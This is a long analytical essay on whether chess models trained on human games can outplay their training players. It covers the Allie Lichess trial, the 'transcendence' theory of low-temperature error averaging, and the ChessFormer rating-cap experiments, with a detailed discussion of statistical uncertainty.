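Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, tested such a program on Lichess. Their model, Allie, learned from 91 million blitz games played in 2022, with each 100-point rating band about equally represented. Given both players' ratings and the moves so far, it predicts the next move, the time a person would spend on it, and the likely result. One version of its search uses 50 rollouts for every move. The other, adaptive version also averages 50, but makes the number for each move proportional to the predicted thinking time.

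Over several weeks, 2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games against four versions of Allie and against Maia. For Maia, the researchers used whichever network was closest to the players' ratings. The table gives each program's performance rating, which is its opponents' average rating plus the rating difference that FIDE's tables assign to its score. A score of 75%, for example, adds 193 points. To calculate the calibration error, the researchers found the difference between the program's performance rating and its opponents' average rating in each 200-point band of opponents, then averaged the differences.

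| Version | Average calibration error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling at temperature 1 | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, greedy, rating condition 2500 | 328 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 rollouts per move | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

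The version of Allie that samples its moves comes closest to the missing control. Given its opponent's rating and sampling at temperature 1, it played about as well as the 1100-rated people it was imitating, but it scored only 11.1% against players above 2400. No version without search could match players at that level, but Allie with adaptive search matched 2500-rated opponents.

These figures are rough. With five programs and eight rating bands, there are about 190 games per combination if players were spread evenly, so even a rating based on a score near 50% is uncertain by roughly 50 points either way. Ratings based on lopsided scores are even less certain. The greedy version plays the same way against everyone, yet its performance rating was 1799 against weak players and 2260 against strong ones. It scored about 98% against the weak players, so a few accidental losses determine that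 estimate.

The trial also casts doubt on the Maia accounts' ratings. Against 1100-rated players, for whom the nearest network is mostly Maia 1100, Maia performed at 1251. That is about 100 points above the middle of Maia 1100's training band, whereas maia1's blitz ratings imply a margin of 260 to 310. Against players above 2400, for whom the nearest network is Maia 1900, Maia scored 12.5%, but a player with maia9's rating of 1644 should score about 1%. Perhaps strong players were careless in the trial, or people who know maia9's habits have pushed its rating down. Either way, a bot's rating can be wrong by hundreds of points. Maia 1100 performed better than its training players in both sets of results, but it is uncertain by how much.

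All the players knew they faced a program, as Zhang, Jacob and colleagues acknowledge. Players often complained of blunders late in the game, and one rated 2038 described the sampling version dropping a piece in a way that didn't resemble an ordinary oversight. Another, rated 1640, thought the bot got weaker and "demotivated" while losing. This is one person's impression, but a model that reads the whole game could behave this way if earlier bad moves lead it to predict the moves of a weaker player.

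### Strength in the network and strength from search

Allie's results against 2500-rated players allow a rough estimate of how much of its strength comes from the network and how much from search. The sampling and greedy versions use the same network and, against these opponents, nearly the same rating condition, so they differ mainly in how they pick moves. Greedy play performed 124 points better, a gain that was already in the network's predictions and is the kind that error averaging provides. Adaptive search added another 268 points through computation during the game. A fixed 50 rollouts per move used the same amount of computing on average as adaptive search, but added only 58 points to the greedy result. The exact division is uncertain with so few games, but greedy play alone left Allie well short of its opponents at this level.

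The division is not quite clean, because search also draws on knowledge in the evaluator that the move predictor may not use. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025) examined this evaluator in the version of their paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR. In decisive games between players within 10 points of each other, it picked the winner from middlegame positions 65.6% of the time, against 62.9% for Stockfish. It estimates how people fare in a position, which may differ from the result of best play. In one opening, Stockfish gave Black a 77% chance of winning, while Allie's evaluator gave White 79%. Black's advantage depended on a series of precise moves, and the person playing Black lost within five moves. The evaluator also missed a tactic in another game, where it favored Black although White could win by sacrificing the queen, which White then did. Search with this evaluator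 favors positions that people tend to win, and it relies on rollouts to find tactics the evaluator misses.

Allie's search uses a human-trained predictor and evaluator, whereas Matilda, Carlson's 2026 model, uses Stockfish's scores to re-rank Maia-3's most likely moves. Any playing strength this added would therefore come partly from an engine. Carlson measured prediction rather than playing strength, but the results indicate what a network without search lacks. In about 5% of some 49,000 test positions from players rated 2800 or above, Maia-3's first choice was at least a pawn worse than the best candidate. The players avoided those moves 69% of the time, and 83% of the time at 3000 and above.

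To check that the improvement came from search, Carlson trained a version without engine scores on the same games. That version cut Maia-3's prediction loss by only about 0.5%. Adding Stockfish's scores gave a further 9.6% reduction for players rated above 3000. Scores from Leela Chess Zero, which searches differently, gave 6.6%, so the effect does not depend on one engine. The same design applied to Go gave almost no gain for amateurs and about 2% for professionals. The gain was similar for professionals of 2014–15, who played before strong Go programs existed, so it probably reflects the players' own calculation and owes little to moves memorized from engines.

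Even with search, the trial cannot show that Allie exceeded the players it learned from, because its training data covered the whole range of Lichess blitz, including players as strong as the 2500-rated opponents it matched. The trial does offer evidence that conditioning held back some of Allie's skill. With the same weights and temperature, the sampling version performed at 1134 when its input described an 1100-rated player and at 2136 when it described a 2500-rated one. Part of that 1,000-point difference must come from the scoring method, since the greedy version's performance rating also rose by 461 points between the two groups although its play had not changed.

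## Theory: when the most common move beats every player who supplied it

Error averaging would explain why maia1 plays better than the people it learned from and why greedy play made Allie stronger, but the most common move in a position can also be a blunder. In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, Zhang and colleagues worked out when a model that learns only from players' moves can outplay all of them. They call this transcendence.

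### The definition

The theory starts with k players, f₁ to f_k. In any position x, player f_i has a probability f_i(y|x) of choosing each move y. "Position" stands for whatever the network receives as input, which may be a whole transcript. For each position in the training data, one of the k players supplies the move, and every player is equally likely to be the one. The recorded moves therefore follow the average of the players' distributions:

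f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x)

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predictions match the true proportions, so a learner that has unlimited data and can represent any function ends up with f̄.

A reward r(x, y) scores each move, for example by an engine's estimate of the mover's winning chances. In every position at least two moves must have different rewards, since otherwise the choice would not matter. R(f) is the average reward that f earns over a set of test positions, and the model transcends if

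R(model) > max R(f_i)

The maximum is the best player's average reward, so the model has to beat that player on average, but not in every position.

### Why sampling at temperature 1 cannot succeed

Zhang and colleagues first prove that a model playing moves with exactly the probabilities it learned never beats the best player (Proposition 1). The expected reward in a position is the sum of each move's probability times its reward. If the model's probabilities are the average of the players' probabilities, its expected reward is the average of the players' expected rewards. This holds in every position, so it also holds across all the test positions:

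R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i)

A model that imitates its players perfectly finds the best move as often as they do on average, so it cannot find it more often than the best of them. If one player finds it 70% of the time and another 50%, a model that imitates both equally finds it 60% of the time. More data or a larger network would not help, because the imitation is already perfect. In Allie's trial, the version that sampled at temperature 1 played about as well as the 1100-rated people it imitated, which fits this result.

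### What low temperature changes

By Proposition 2, the model beats the best player at all temperatures from 0 up to some positive value exactly when greedy play beats that player. As the temperature falls towards 0, sampling approaches greedy play, which chooses tied moves with equal probability, so the model's average reward approaches that of greedy play. If greedy play beats the best player, even slightly, sampling also does at every low enough temperature. The converse holds because the range includes temperature 0, which Zhang and colleagues define as greedy play.

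A model that fails to beat its players with greedy play (temperature 0) might still beat them at a moderate temperature, so the proposition does not make greedy play the best choice. Suppose all the players are alike and choose between the best move and a single blunder in each position. They play the best move 49% of the time in half of the positions and 60% of the time in the other half, or 54.5% overall. Greedy play always blunders in the first half and always plays the best move in the second, so it is right in only 50% of positions. At temperature 0.2, the model plays the best move 45% of the time in the first half and 88% in the second, or 67% overall.

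### A worked example

A blog post by Zhang and colleagues illustrates the effect with two players who each choose a bad move more often than the best one. Suppose each finds the best move 40% of the time and blunders the other 60%, but they make different blunders. The average gives the best move 40% and each blunder 30%, so the best move becomes the most likely one. If they make the same blunder instead, the average gives the best move 40% and the blunder 60%.

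| Temperature | Best move played, different blunders | Best move played, same blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2% |
| Greedy play | 100% | 0% |

Greedy play is perfect, and far better than either player, when the two make different blunders, but it is worse than both when they make the same one. In that case, lowering the temperature only makes the mistake more consistent.

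These figures apply temperature to logits. Zhang and colleagues' theory applies it to probabilities, which would give the best move a 36% chance at temperature 1, 38% at 0.5 and 58% at 0.1 when players make different blunders. Proposition 2 holds either way, because its proof uses only the greedy limit, but the temperature at which a model overtakes its players depends on which method is used.

Suppose each of the two players makes a shared blunder with probability s, a blunder of their own with probability 0.6 − s, and the best move with probability 0.4. Greedy play finds the best move as long as s is below 0.4, so just under two-thirds of the players' blunders can be the same move. Slightly above that share, greedy play blunders every time. The players' errors therefore don't need to be independent, as long as the best move is more common than any single wrong move.

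### One noisy player, or many specialists

Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature always works in two idealized cases. In the first, all the data come from one player who picks a random legal move with probability ρ and otherwise plays a best move. In a position with 30 legal moves and one best move, a player with ρ = 0.9 plays the best move with probability 0.1 + 0.9/30 = 13% and each other move with probability 3%. Greedy play is perfect even though the player moves at random nine times out of ten. At temperature 0.5 the model plays the best move 39% of the time, and at 0.2 it plays it 98% of the time.

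In the second case, each of k players is perfect in one kind of position and plays at random in the others. With ten such specialists and 30 legal moves, the average again gives the best move 13% and every other move 3%. Greedy play then finds the best move everywhere, while each specialist finds it reliably only in one kind of position. Greedy play beats every specialist only if the test includes at least two kinds of position, because a specialist tested only on its own kind is already perfect. The recorded moves would look the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine whether the model is removing one player's mistakes or pooling the knowledge of ten.

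Both cases assume that somebody knows the right answer and that wrong moves are spread evenly. Weak chess players don't fully meet either condition. Many of them make the same wrong moves, such as natural-looking captures and threats, and in some positions none of them may know the best move.

Psychologists had found a similar effect of noise removal decades earlier. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who had used scores on a personality questionnaire to rate how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted that person's ratings from the scores, without using the true diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's correlated 0.31. The formula gave the same answer to the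 same scores every time, without the inconsistency that fatigue and distraction cause in a person's judgments.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists did better still, at 0.35, but the best single psychologist reached 0.39. Pooling beat the typical judge but not the best one, so it would not have met Zhang and colleagues' definition. The same can happen in chess. Suppose players' errors are scattered in 80% of positions but converge on the same blunder in the other 20%, so that greedy play finds the best move 80% of the time. A typical player who finds it in 70% of the first kind of position and 30% of the second averages 62%. A better player who finds it in 90% and 50% averages 82%, slightly more than greedy play.

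### Greedy play as an election

Zhang and colleagues connect their result to ensemble methods, in which several separately trained models vote on each answer. They cite earlier research which found that diverse teams of Go programs could outperform uniform teams, even ones whose members were individually stronger. A human-trained network is a single model, but it learns how often players choose each move, which is similar to counting their votes, and greedy play then selects the move it predicts is most common.

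In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote between two options becomes more reliable as voters are added, provided that they judge independently and each is right more than half the time. Chess positions usually offer many more than two moves, but List and Goodin extended the theorem to any number of options in *Epistemic Democracy* (2001). If every voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the correct option is the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as voters are added. Voters who are right only 40% of the time can meet this condition, as in the worked example.

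The smaller the correct option's lead, the more voters it takes to elect it reliably. List and Goodin calculate that if each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the correct one of three options, and 35% and 25% chances of choosing the others, the correct option wins outright 41% of the time with 11 voters, 69% with 101 and 97% with 1,001. With a split of 34%, 33% and 33%, it wins only 49% of the time even with 1,001 voters. Greedy play in Zhang and colleagues' theory corresponds to an unlimited number of voters, because the learner knows f̄ exactly. A real network has to estimate the proportions from a finite number of games, so it may rank the wrong move first when the best move leads by only a percentage point or two.

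List and Goodin also assume that exactly one option is correct. Chess positions often have several good moves, and these can split the vote. Suppose 30% of players make the same blunder, and the other 70% divide 25%, 25% and 20% among three sound moves. Greedy play blunders every time, although most of the players would have avoided it. Zhang and colleagues allow for several best moves in their idealized cases, but errors in those cases are spread evenly, so no wrong move can be more common than a best one.

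Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* compares Zhang and colleagues' result to Francis Galton's ox, a common illustration of the wisdom of crowds. The average of many people's guesses at an animal's weight is likely to be better than most individual guesses. The comparison helps explain the effect of noise, but voting on moves works differently from averaging numbers. Guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low, so the average can be a weight that nobody guessed. A vote can only select a move that somebody played, so a good move wins only if players choose it more often than any other.

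For the same reason, greedy play in this theory chooses only moves that some player in the data would make. A whole game of such moves may still be better than any of those players could play. Zhang and colleagues say their effect is not evidence that a model can produce "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising."

### How far chess players share their errors

Whether averaging helps in practice depends on how much players' errors overlap. In a blog post, Zhang and colleagues imagine an auditorium of 1000-rated players shouting moves to a beginner, who plays the loudest suggestion. The beginner should do better than any one of them, provided that most of the audience doesn't lapse at once. The condition should be stricter, because a blunder wins the vote if more players shout it than any other move, even if most of the audience is shouting something else.

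Some of the best evidence on where players go wrong comes from endgames. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. They defined a blunder as any move that worsened that result, such as one that turned a win into a draw, so they didn't need engine evaluations. Their data contained 24.6 million decisions by online amateurs and 880,000 by the strongest tournament players. Features of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time remaining did. In some positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

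Players therefore tend to err in the same positions, but they may choose different wrong moves. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan found that two kinds of position were especially common in their data. In the first, only one move kept the result. If such a position has 20 legal moves and the errors are spread evenly over the other 19, the correct move is the most common one as long as slightly more than 5% of players choose it. In the second, only one move was a blunder. Everyone who errs there makes the same mistake, while the other players are divided among the sound moves, so a model that always plays the most common move can blunder even if a clear majority of players would not. Such a model can play correctly in one position and blunder in another even when players blunder equally often in both.

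Some mistakes are specific to particular players. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) compared Maia networks tuned to single players with the untuned Maia 1900. The tuned networks gave higher probabilities to the players' actual moves at every level of quality, from the best moves to very large mistakes. Excluding openings, their perplexity was 1.95, compared with 2.15 for Maia 1900. Differences in taste cannot explain the gain on serious mistakes, and averaging across players removes errors that are specific to one player.

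Other blunders are the most common move in their positions. *Playing Dumb* (2026) assembled more than a million transitional positions in which Maia-2's top-ranked move at the lowest rating condition is a blunder, so greedy play at that condition would go wrong in all of them. Because the positions were selected for this property, their number doesn't show how often a model meets one in play. But unless Maia-2 has badly misjudged what weak players do, their blunders are not all scattered across different moves.

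Adding more players cannot correct a shared blunder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never communicate can still err together when the same evidence misleads them. Statisticians can remove this dependence by considering each set of circumstances separately, but in some of them most voters will be wrong. In chess, the main circumstance that players share is the position. Two strangers facing the same trap are both likely to fall into it, even though they choose their moves independently. Ten times as many games would only give a network stronger evidence that the losing move is the most common one.

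### Where real games depart from the theory

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. They assume that each player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, whereas players choose their openings and steer towards positions they like. A transcript also contains clues to who is playing. A network that picks up these clues learns a weighted average,

f̂(y|x) = Σ w_i(x) f_i(y|x)

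where w_i(x) is the probability that player i is the one to move, given the input. Proposition 1 no longer applies, and Zhang and colleagues note that a model might then beat its players even without low temperature.

For example, player A finds the best move 80% of the time in open positions and 40% in closed ones, and player B does the reverse. Each averages 60% on a test with equal numbers of both. If each supplies 90% of the training moves in the positions that suit them, the model at temperature 1 finds the best move 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% of the time in both kinds, so it beats both players on this test. But A's rating comes from the games A actually plays, in which nine positions out of ten are open, and A also finds the best move in 76% of those positions. A model that beats its players on a common set of positions may therefore not have a higher rating than they do.

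Clues about the player can also change how much weight the network gives to different players' moves as the game goes on. Greedy play produces fewer blunders than sampling, so its later positions may look like those of the strongest players in the data, and the network would then give those players' moves more weight. Greedy play would then benefit both from avoiding scattered errors and from basing its later moves on those of better players. The theory leaves out the second benefit, which comes from conditioning, because it assumes that every player has equal weight.

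The theory's second simplification is to score moves one at a time in fixed positions, whereas ratings depend on whole games. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves and a single blunder loses it. A player who blunders on 2% of moves finishes the game without blundering 45% of the time, and one who blunders on 1% does so 67% of the time. A small improvement per move can therefore add many rating points.

Compounding also makes sampling at temperature 1 less effective than Proposition 1 suggests. If one player never blunders and another blunders on 4% of moves, they play clean games 100% and 20% of the time respectively, or 60% on average. A model that mixes their moves in equal parts blunders on 2% of moves and plays a clean game only 45% of the time. Its moves are as good as theirs on average, but it can make the weaker player's blunders in any game.

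A model's moves affect which positions it faces later, so Zhang and colleagues define a quantity called "favor". In the positions that the low-temperature version reaches during play, they compare the expected reward of its moves with that of moves sampled at temperature 1. They adapted this from the performance difference lemma in reinforcement learning, which breaks the total gap between two strategies into such comparisons. The lemma values a move by how well the temperature 1 strategy would do afterwards, whereas favor uses Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances. Stockfish may rate a sharp move highly even if it leads to a position the network cannot handle, so favor measures the quality of the moves more directly than the results they will bring.

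The theory assumes a separate vote in every position, but most middlegame positions occur only once. When Zhang and colleagues sampled a million games from each of three rating-capped datasets, they found only about 2,700 to 3,200 positions per dataset with more than 100 recorded moves, mostly from the opening, early middlegame and endgame. When a position occurs only once, the network has one recorded move to learn from and must otherwise rely on positions it treats as similar.

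Borrowing votes from similar positions can help or hurt the model. A network that groups positions sensibly may find the right defense in a position that none of its training players faced, because most of them defended against the same threat in other positions. But a trap usually works because the position looks like one in which the natural move is safe. If the network misses the difference, it counts votes from the safe positions and plays the losing move with confidence, even if most players in the actual position would have noticed the danger. The theory cannot predict how much a model gains from averaging, because nobody can count the votes in most of the positions that decide games. Researchers have to measure the gain by training models on games from players below a known rating and having the models play.

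## Controlled experiment: training only on low-rated games

The ratings of the Lichess bots cannot show whether a model outplays the people it learned from, because nobody controlled who those people were or how the bots chose their moves. Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that controls both, inspired by maia1, which played at around 1500 after learning from players rated 1100 to 1199. The researchers trained new networks on games by players below a fixed rating cap, then measured how strongly each network played at several temperatures.

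### Three models, three rating caps

Zhang and colleagues started from about a billion games that people played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They capped the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500 and trained one transformer on each of the three sets, naming the models ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500. The caps set no minimum rating, so the 1500 set also includes the players in the 1000 and 1300 sets.

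Each model has about 50 million parameters in 16 layers and learned to predict the next character of a game transcript, which contained the moves and the result. The models received no ratings, board or rules, and nothing in the program stopped them from producing an illegal move.

The researchers rated the models against three weakened settings of Stockfish 16.1, levels 1, 3 and 5, with 100 milliseconds a move. Several hundred Lichess games against maia1, maia5 and maia9 had put these levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer played 100 games against each level. The program added each Stockfish move to the transcript, and the model predicted the next move. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At very low temperature the five attempts are nearly always identical, so one illegal prediction usually loses the game and lowers the model's rating just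 as weak play would.

| Model | Rating at temperature 0.001 | Rating at temperature 1 | Gain over the cap at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1000 | 1450 to 1500 | not above 1000 | 450 to 500 |
| ChessFormer 1300 | about 1500 | not above 1300 | about 200 |
| ChessFormer 1500 | about 1500 | not above 1500 | none |

Zhang and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. They report the result for ChessFormer 1000 as around 1500 in one place and about 1450 in another. The entries for temperature 1 follow from their finding that the models exceeded their caps only at low temperature. That finding agrees with their theory that a model reproducing its players' moves in the right proportions can never beat the best of them.

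A player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000, so ChessFormer 1000 should win nearly every game against the strongest people it learned from. Conditioning alone cannot explain a gain this large. A network that infers from a transcript that it should imitate a strong player can only imitate the players in its data, and none of them was rated above 1000. Strong players with misleading ratings are also unlikely to explain the result. New Lichess accounts start at 1500, so a strong newcomer would have to lose many games before falling below the 1000 cap.

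### How far to trust the numbers

All three opponents were stronger than the models, so the researchers inferred every ChessFormer rating from matches the model mostly lost. The Elo formula shows what score a player of a given strength should expect from these 300 games and how precisely that score determines the rating.

| True rating | Points from 100 games with level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Approximate 95% margin on the rating |
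|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 4 | 1 | 0 | ±155 |
| 1300 | 19 | 4 | 1 | ±75 |
| 1450 | 36 | 9 | 2 | ±60 |
| 1500 | 43 | 12 | 2 | ±55 |

A player rated 1000 would score only about five points in all, and four lucky wins would move its estimated rating by about 100 points. The ratings at temperature 1 are therefore much less certain than those at 0.001, as is any estimate of how many rating points low temperature adds. The main result is more secure, because a 1000-rated player could not plausibly score 36 points against level 1 by luck, as long as level 1 really is rated about 1550.

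ChessFormer's rating depends on a chain of comparisons. The Maia bots got their ratings from games against people on Lichess, the Stockfish levels from games against the bots, and ChessFormer from games against Stockfish. ChessFormer never played a person. Zhang and colleagues attach an uncertainty of about 45 points to levels 1 and 3 and 59 points to level 5, but this covers only chance in the calibration games. If the bots' ratings are wrong, the Stockfish and ChessFormer ratings are wrong too. Level 5 is an extreme case because its rating of 2142 came from games against bots, the strongest of which, maia9, had a blitz rating of about 1644.

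The weak end of the rating scale matters most for this experiment. The trial of Allie suggested that the maia1 account's blitz rating may be 160 to 210 points too high. If so, the ratings of Stockfish level 1 and all three ChessFormers are probably too high as well. However, maia9's account seems to be rated too low, which may offset part of this error.

A 200-point correction would leave ChessFormer 1000 at 1250 or more, still well above its cap, but would bring ChessFormer 1300 down to about 1300, with no gain. The cap also applies across rating pools. The researchers describe no filter by speed, so a player rated 1000 in bullet and one rated 1000 in classical chess would both pass it. The evidence for skill beyond the training players is therefore strong for the lowest cap and weak for the middle one. Whether ChessFormer 1500 exceeds its cap is just as unclear, because the same uncertainty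 could hide a true gain of 50 or even 100 points.

### The missing clock

People's ratings include the games they lose on time, but a model never runs out of time. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a technical report on a chess model that plays in a style the user describes in words, found that 24.5% of Lichess blitz games end because a player's time runs out.

Suppose two equal players each lose an eighth of their games on time, and a program takes the place of one of them. It plays the same moves but never runs out of time. The program still wins the games in which its opponent runs out of time, and the games it would have lost on time now continue. If it scores half the points in the continued games, its total rises from 50% to about 56%, an advantage of 44 rating points. If it wins all of them, its total rises to 62.5%, an advantage of 89 points.

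Time trouble therefore explains a modest part of a 450-point gain and perhaps half of a 200-point gain. It affects the estimate through the Maia bots, whose human opponents had clocks, because neither side was in time trouble in ChessFormer's games against Stockfish. It is probably one reason the bots' ratings look high, so adding its full effect to the possible calibration error would count part of it twice.

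Time pressure also affects the training data. Badanin dropped games that ended on time and cut every remaining game at the first move played with less than 15 seconds left, and the Maia researchers had a similar rule. Zhang and colleagues mention no such filter. Without one, ChessFormer's data would include hurried moves that the same players would not have made with a minute to think. These mistakes are likely to be scattered, which makes them the easiest kind for low temperature to remove. Some of the gain would then be strength the players had but could not show at that speed.

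### Which moves improved

ChessFormer 1000 has higher ratings at low temperature, and Zhang and colleagues ran a second analysis to find where its play improves. They took 100 games that it played at temperature 0.001 against Stockfish level 1, averaging 38.2 moves each. In each position they drew 100 alternative moves from the same network at temperature 1, for 382,000 samples in total. They used Stockfish's estimate of the model's winning chances after each move to calculate favor, the gain in winning chances over temperature 1. They also checked how often a move was among Stockfish's top choices after one second of analysis.

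| Temperature | Average winning chances | Gain over temperature 1 | Engine's best move | Among its top three | Among its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | – | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 1.0 points | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 2.15 points | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

In an earlier version of the results, on Zhang and colleagues' project page, the two gains were 2.17 and 1.01 points, so the averages hardly changed.

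Most positions contributed little to the average gain, but some improved by more than 5 percentage points. Error averaging should produce this pattern. In a quiet position, several moves are about equally good, so it matters little which one the model samples. But if the network gives a 30% probability to a move that loses 30 percentage points of winning chances, avoiding that move gains 9 points on average. A few such positions usually decide a game between weak players.

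The researchers illustrate this with positions from play. In one, Black can capture a bishop or a rook with the queen, but either capture loses the queen on the next move. As the temperature falls, the probability shifts to a safe pawn capture that also gives check. In another, a black rook is pinned against its queen, and only one rook move avoids heavy losses, which the model chooses at low temperature. In both positions, a hurried player grabs something or misses a threat, while many others notice the danger. The researchers chose these positions as illustrations, so the examples show how the mechanism works but not how often it applies.

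The gains per move cannot be summed to predict a game's result. Multiplying 2.15 points by 38 moves gives 82 points, more than a player who starts from a level position could gain in total. The sum is too high because further mistakes don't matter once a game is lost, and a weakened opponent's mistakes offset some of the model's. Favor is good evidence that the low-temperature moves are better, but a poor guide to how many extra games they win.

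Even at temperature 0.001, the model chose the engine's best move less than a third of the time, and in a third of positions its move was outside the top five. Low temperature removed some of the network's learned mistakes but left many others, either because most of the low-rated players it learned from made them too or because the network processed the position incorrectly. The same analysis of ChessFormer 1500 would have helped show why that model failed to beat the players it learned from. If low temperature improved its moves by as much, something else would have to explain the failure.

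### Diversity as an explanation for the failure at 1500

Zhang and colleagues attribute ChessFormer 1500's result to a lack of diversity among the players it was trained on. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is in effect a noisy 1500-rated player, so removing the noise gives play close to 1500, but that a 1500-rated player is not a noisy 2000-rated one.

They measured diversity by how much players disagree in the same position. If a fraction f(y) of the players chose move y, the entropy of their choices is

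H = −Σ f(y) log₂ f(y)

and dividing it by log₂ of the number of legal moves gives a value between 0, when everyone plays the same move, and 1, when all legal moves are equally popular. The hundred players in the earlier example, who split 60, 30 and 10 among three moves, have an entropy of 1.30 bits. If the position has 30 legal moves, the maximum is 4.91 bits and the normalized value is 0.26.

The researchers averaged this over the positions with more than 100 recorded moves in each training set. The average fell as the rating cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500, as it should if their explanation is correct.

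They also built a small artificial problem in which diversity matters. Five simulated experts sort random inputs of 100 numbers into ten classes. Each expert uses the correct rule with random errors added to it, and a linear model learns from 10,000 examples, each labelled by one expert at random. The model beat the best expert when the experts differed a lot and the temperature was low. The experts' errors are independent by design, so greater diversity always cancels more of the error.

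Normalized entropy measures how much players disagree, regardless of how good their moves are, so it does not show whether averaging would remove their errors. If 60% of players find the best move, 30% make one blunder and 10% make another, the entropy is 0.26. If 60% make the first blunder, 30% find the best move and 10% make the second blunder, the entropy is still 0.26, but greedy play, which picks the most common move, goes from always right to always wrong. Players who divide evenly among ten sound moves would score 0.68 without making any mistakes that averaging could remove.

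The averages also cover different sets of positions, with 2,681 common positions for the 1000 cap and 3,037 and 3,169 for the higher caps. Stronger players follow the same opening lines for longer, and players who know a line agree about the next move. Part of the fall in entropy may therefore come from memorized openings, which have little to do with the middlegame blunders that low temperature corrects. The researchers acknowledge that the measure also leaves out most of the middlegame, where few positions repeat.

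The follow-up paper *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), which shares three authors with the ChessFormer study, states the requirement more precisely by separating three ways a model can outperform its sources. In skill denoising, low temperature helps as long as the sources' errors are uncorrelated. In skill selection, the model learns from specialists, provided that they mostly produce data within their own specialty. In skill generalization, it combines what different sources know to handle new cases. ChessFormer 1000 is an example of denoising. For ChessFormer 1500, the relevant question is how correlated its players' errors are, which cannot be determined from an entropy value. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* describes its controlled set-up as limited and calls for tests in more realistic settings.

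### A ceiling near 1500

The three models had caps 500 points apart and ended up within about 50 points of one another. Seen this way, ChessFormer 1500's margin over its players shrank because the players were stronger, while the model's own strength barely changed. The Maia bots show a milder version of this pattern, with ratings much closer together than those of the players they learned from.

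The flat result is harder to attribute to diversity because the training sets overlap. ChessFormer 1500 learned from the same population as ChessFormer 1300, plus somewhat better players. Adding them should move votes from blunders to good moves, so greedy play should improve at least a little. If it did not, something other than the players' votes may have limited the model, such as network size, the amount of training, or the difficulty of playing from a transcript without a board.

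Each ChessFormer trained for 100,000 steps of 125,000 characters, or 12.5 billion characters in total, which is about 30 million games at roughly 400 characters a game. The learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the network, was scheduled to fall gradually from 0.0003 to a tenth of that over 400,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues stopped a quarter of the way through this schedule, when the usual cosine formula gives about 87% of the peak rate. Networks generally improve as the rate falls, so all three may have learned less from their data than they could have.

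Badanin's model gives some idea of how much strength additional training can add. It reached about 1700 on an engine scale after 5% of its training data, some 50 million games, then climbed slowly to 1837 over the remaining billion. These figures do not transfer to ChessFormer, because Badanin's model has four times as many parameters and uses a different notation for moves, but they suggest that a network trained on 30 million games may still gain something like a hundred points.

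A limit on skill set by network size is easier to test, because Badanin played his model CHSM8 against several public models, including ChessFormer 1500. Each match had 200 games from fixed openings, with the colors swapped, and both models always played the legal move they gave the highest probability. A chess library ruled out illegal moves, so ChessFormer 1500 lost no games by forfeit, which was possible in its original evaluation.

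| Opponent of CHSM8 | Parameters | Rating points behind CHSM8 | Implied lead over ChessFormer 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, rating condition 2000 | 23 million | 100 | 263 |
| Chess-GPT | 51 million | 166 | 197 |
| chess-gpt2-uci | 86 million | 298 | 65 |
| ChessGPT-base | 2.8 billion | 330 | 33 |
| ChessFormer 1500 | 51 million | 363 | – |

The most useful comparison is with Chess-GPT, which Adam Karvonen trained in 2024 on games that included much stronger players. It has the same number of layers and parameters as ChessFormer and also reads transcripts one character at a time, and ChessFormer's training code is based on it. Chess-GPT was about 200 points stronger, give or take roughly 80. If ChessFormer 1500 plays at 1500 on the scale of its own evaluation, Chess-GPT should play at about 1700 on that scale. This estimate is indirect because the two models did not play each other, and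 it assumes that results against CHSM8 carry over.

Model size is evidently a weak predictor of playing strength in this group. ChessGPT-base, a language model trained on games, books and forum posts, has 55 times as many parameters as ChessFormer 1500 but was hardly stronger. Maia-2, which receives the board position and learned from players at every level, was 263 points stronger with fewer than half the parameters.

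These matches show that transcript models of this size are not all limited to about 1500, but networks trained as ChessFormer was may still be, because part of Chess-GPT's lead may come from a longer or better training run. Testing whether the schedule or the players' ratings set that limit would require training the ChessFormer network on the same schedule with a much higher rating cap, or none. If it still played at 1500, the schedule would be the limit, and the gain of ChessFormer 1000 would be smaller than averaging alone could have produced. If it played at 1700, the players' ratings would be the limit. The code Zhang and colleagues released has options named for a lowest and a highest rating, which would also allow training only on players rated between, say, 1300 and 1500.

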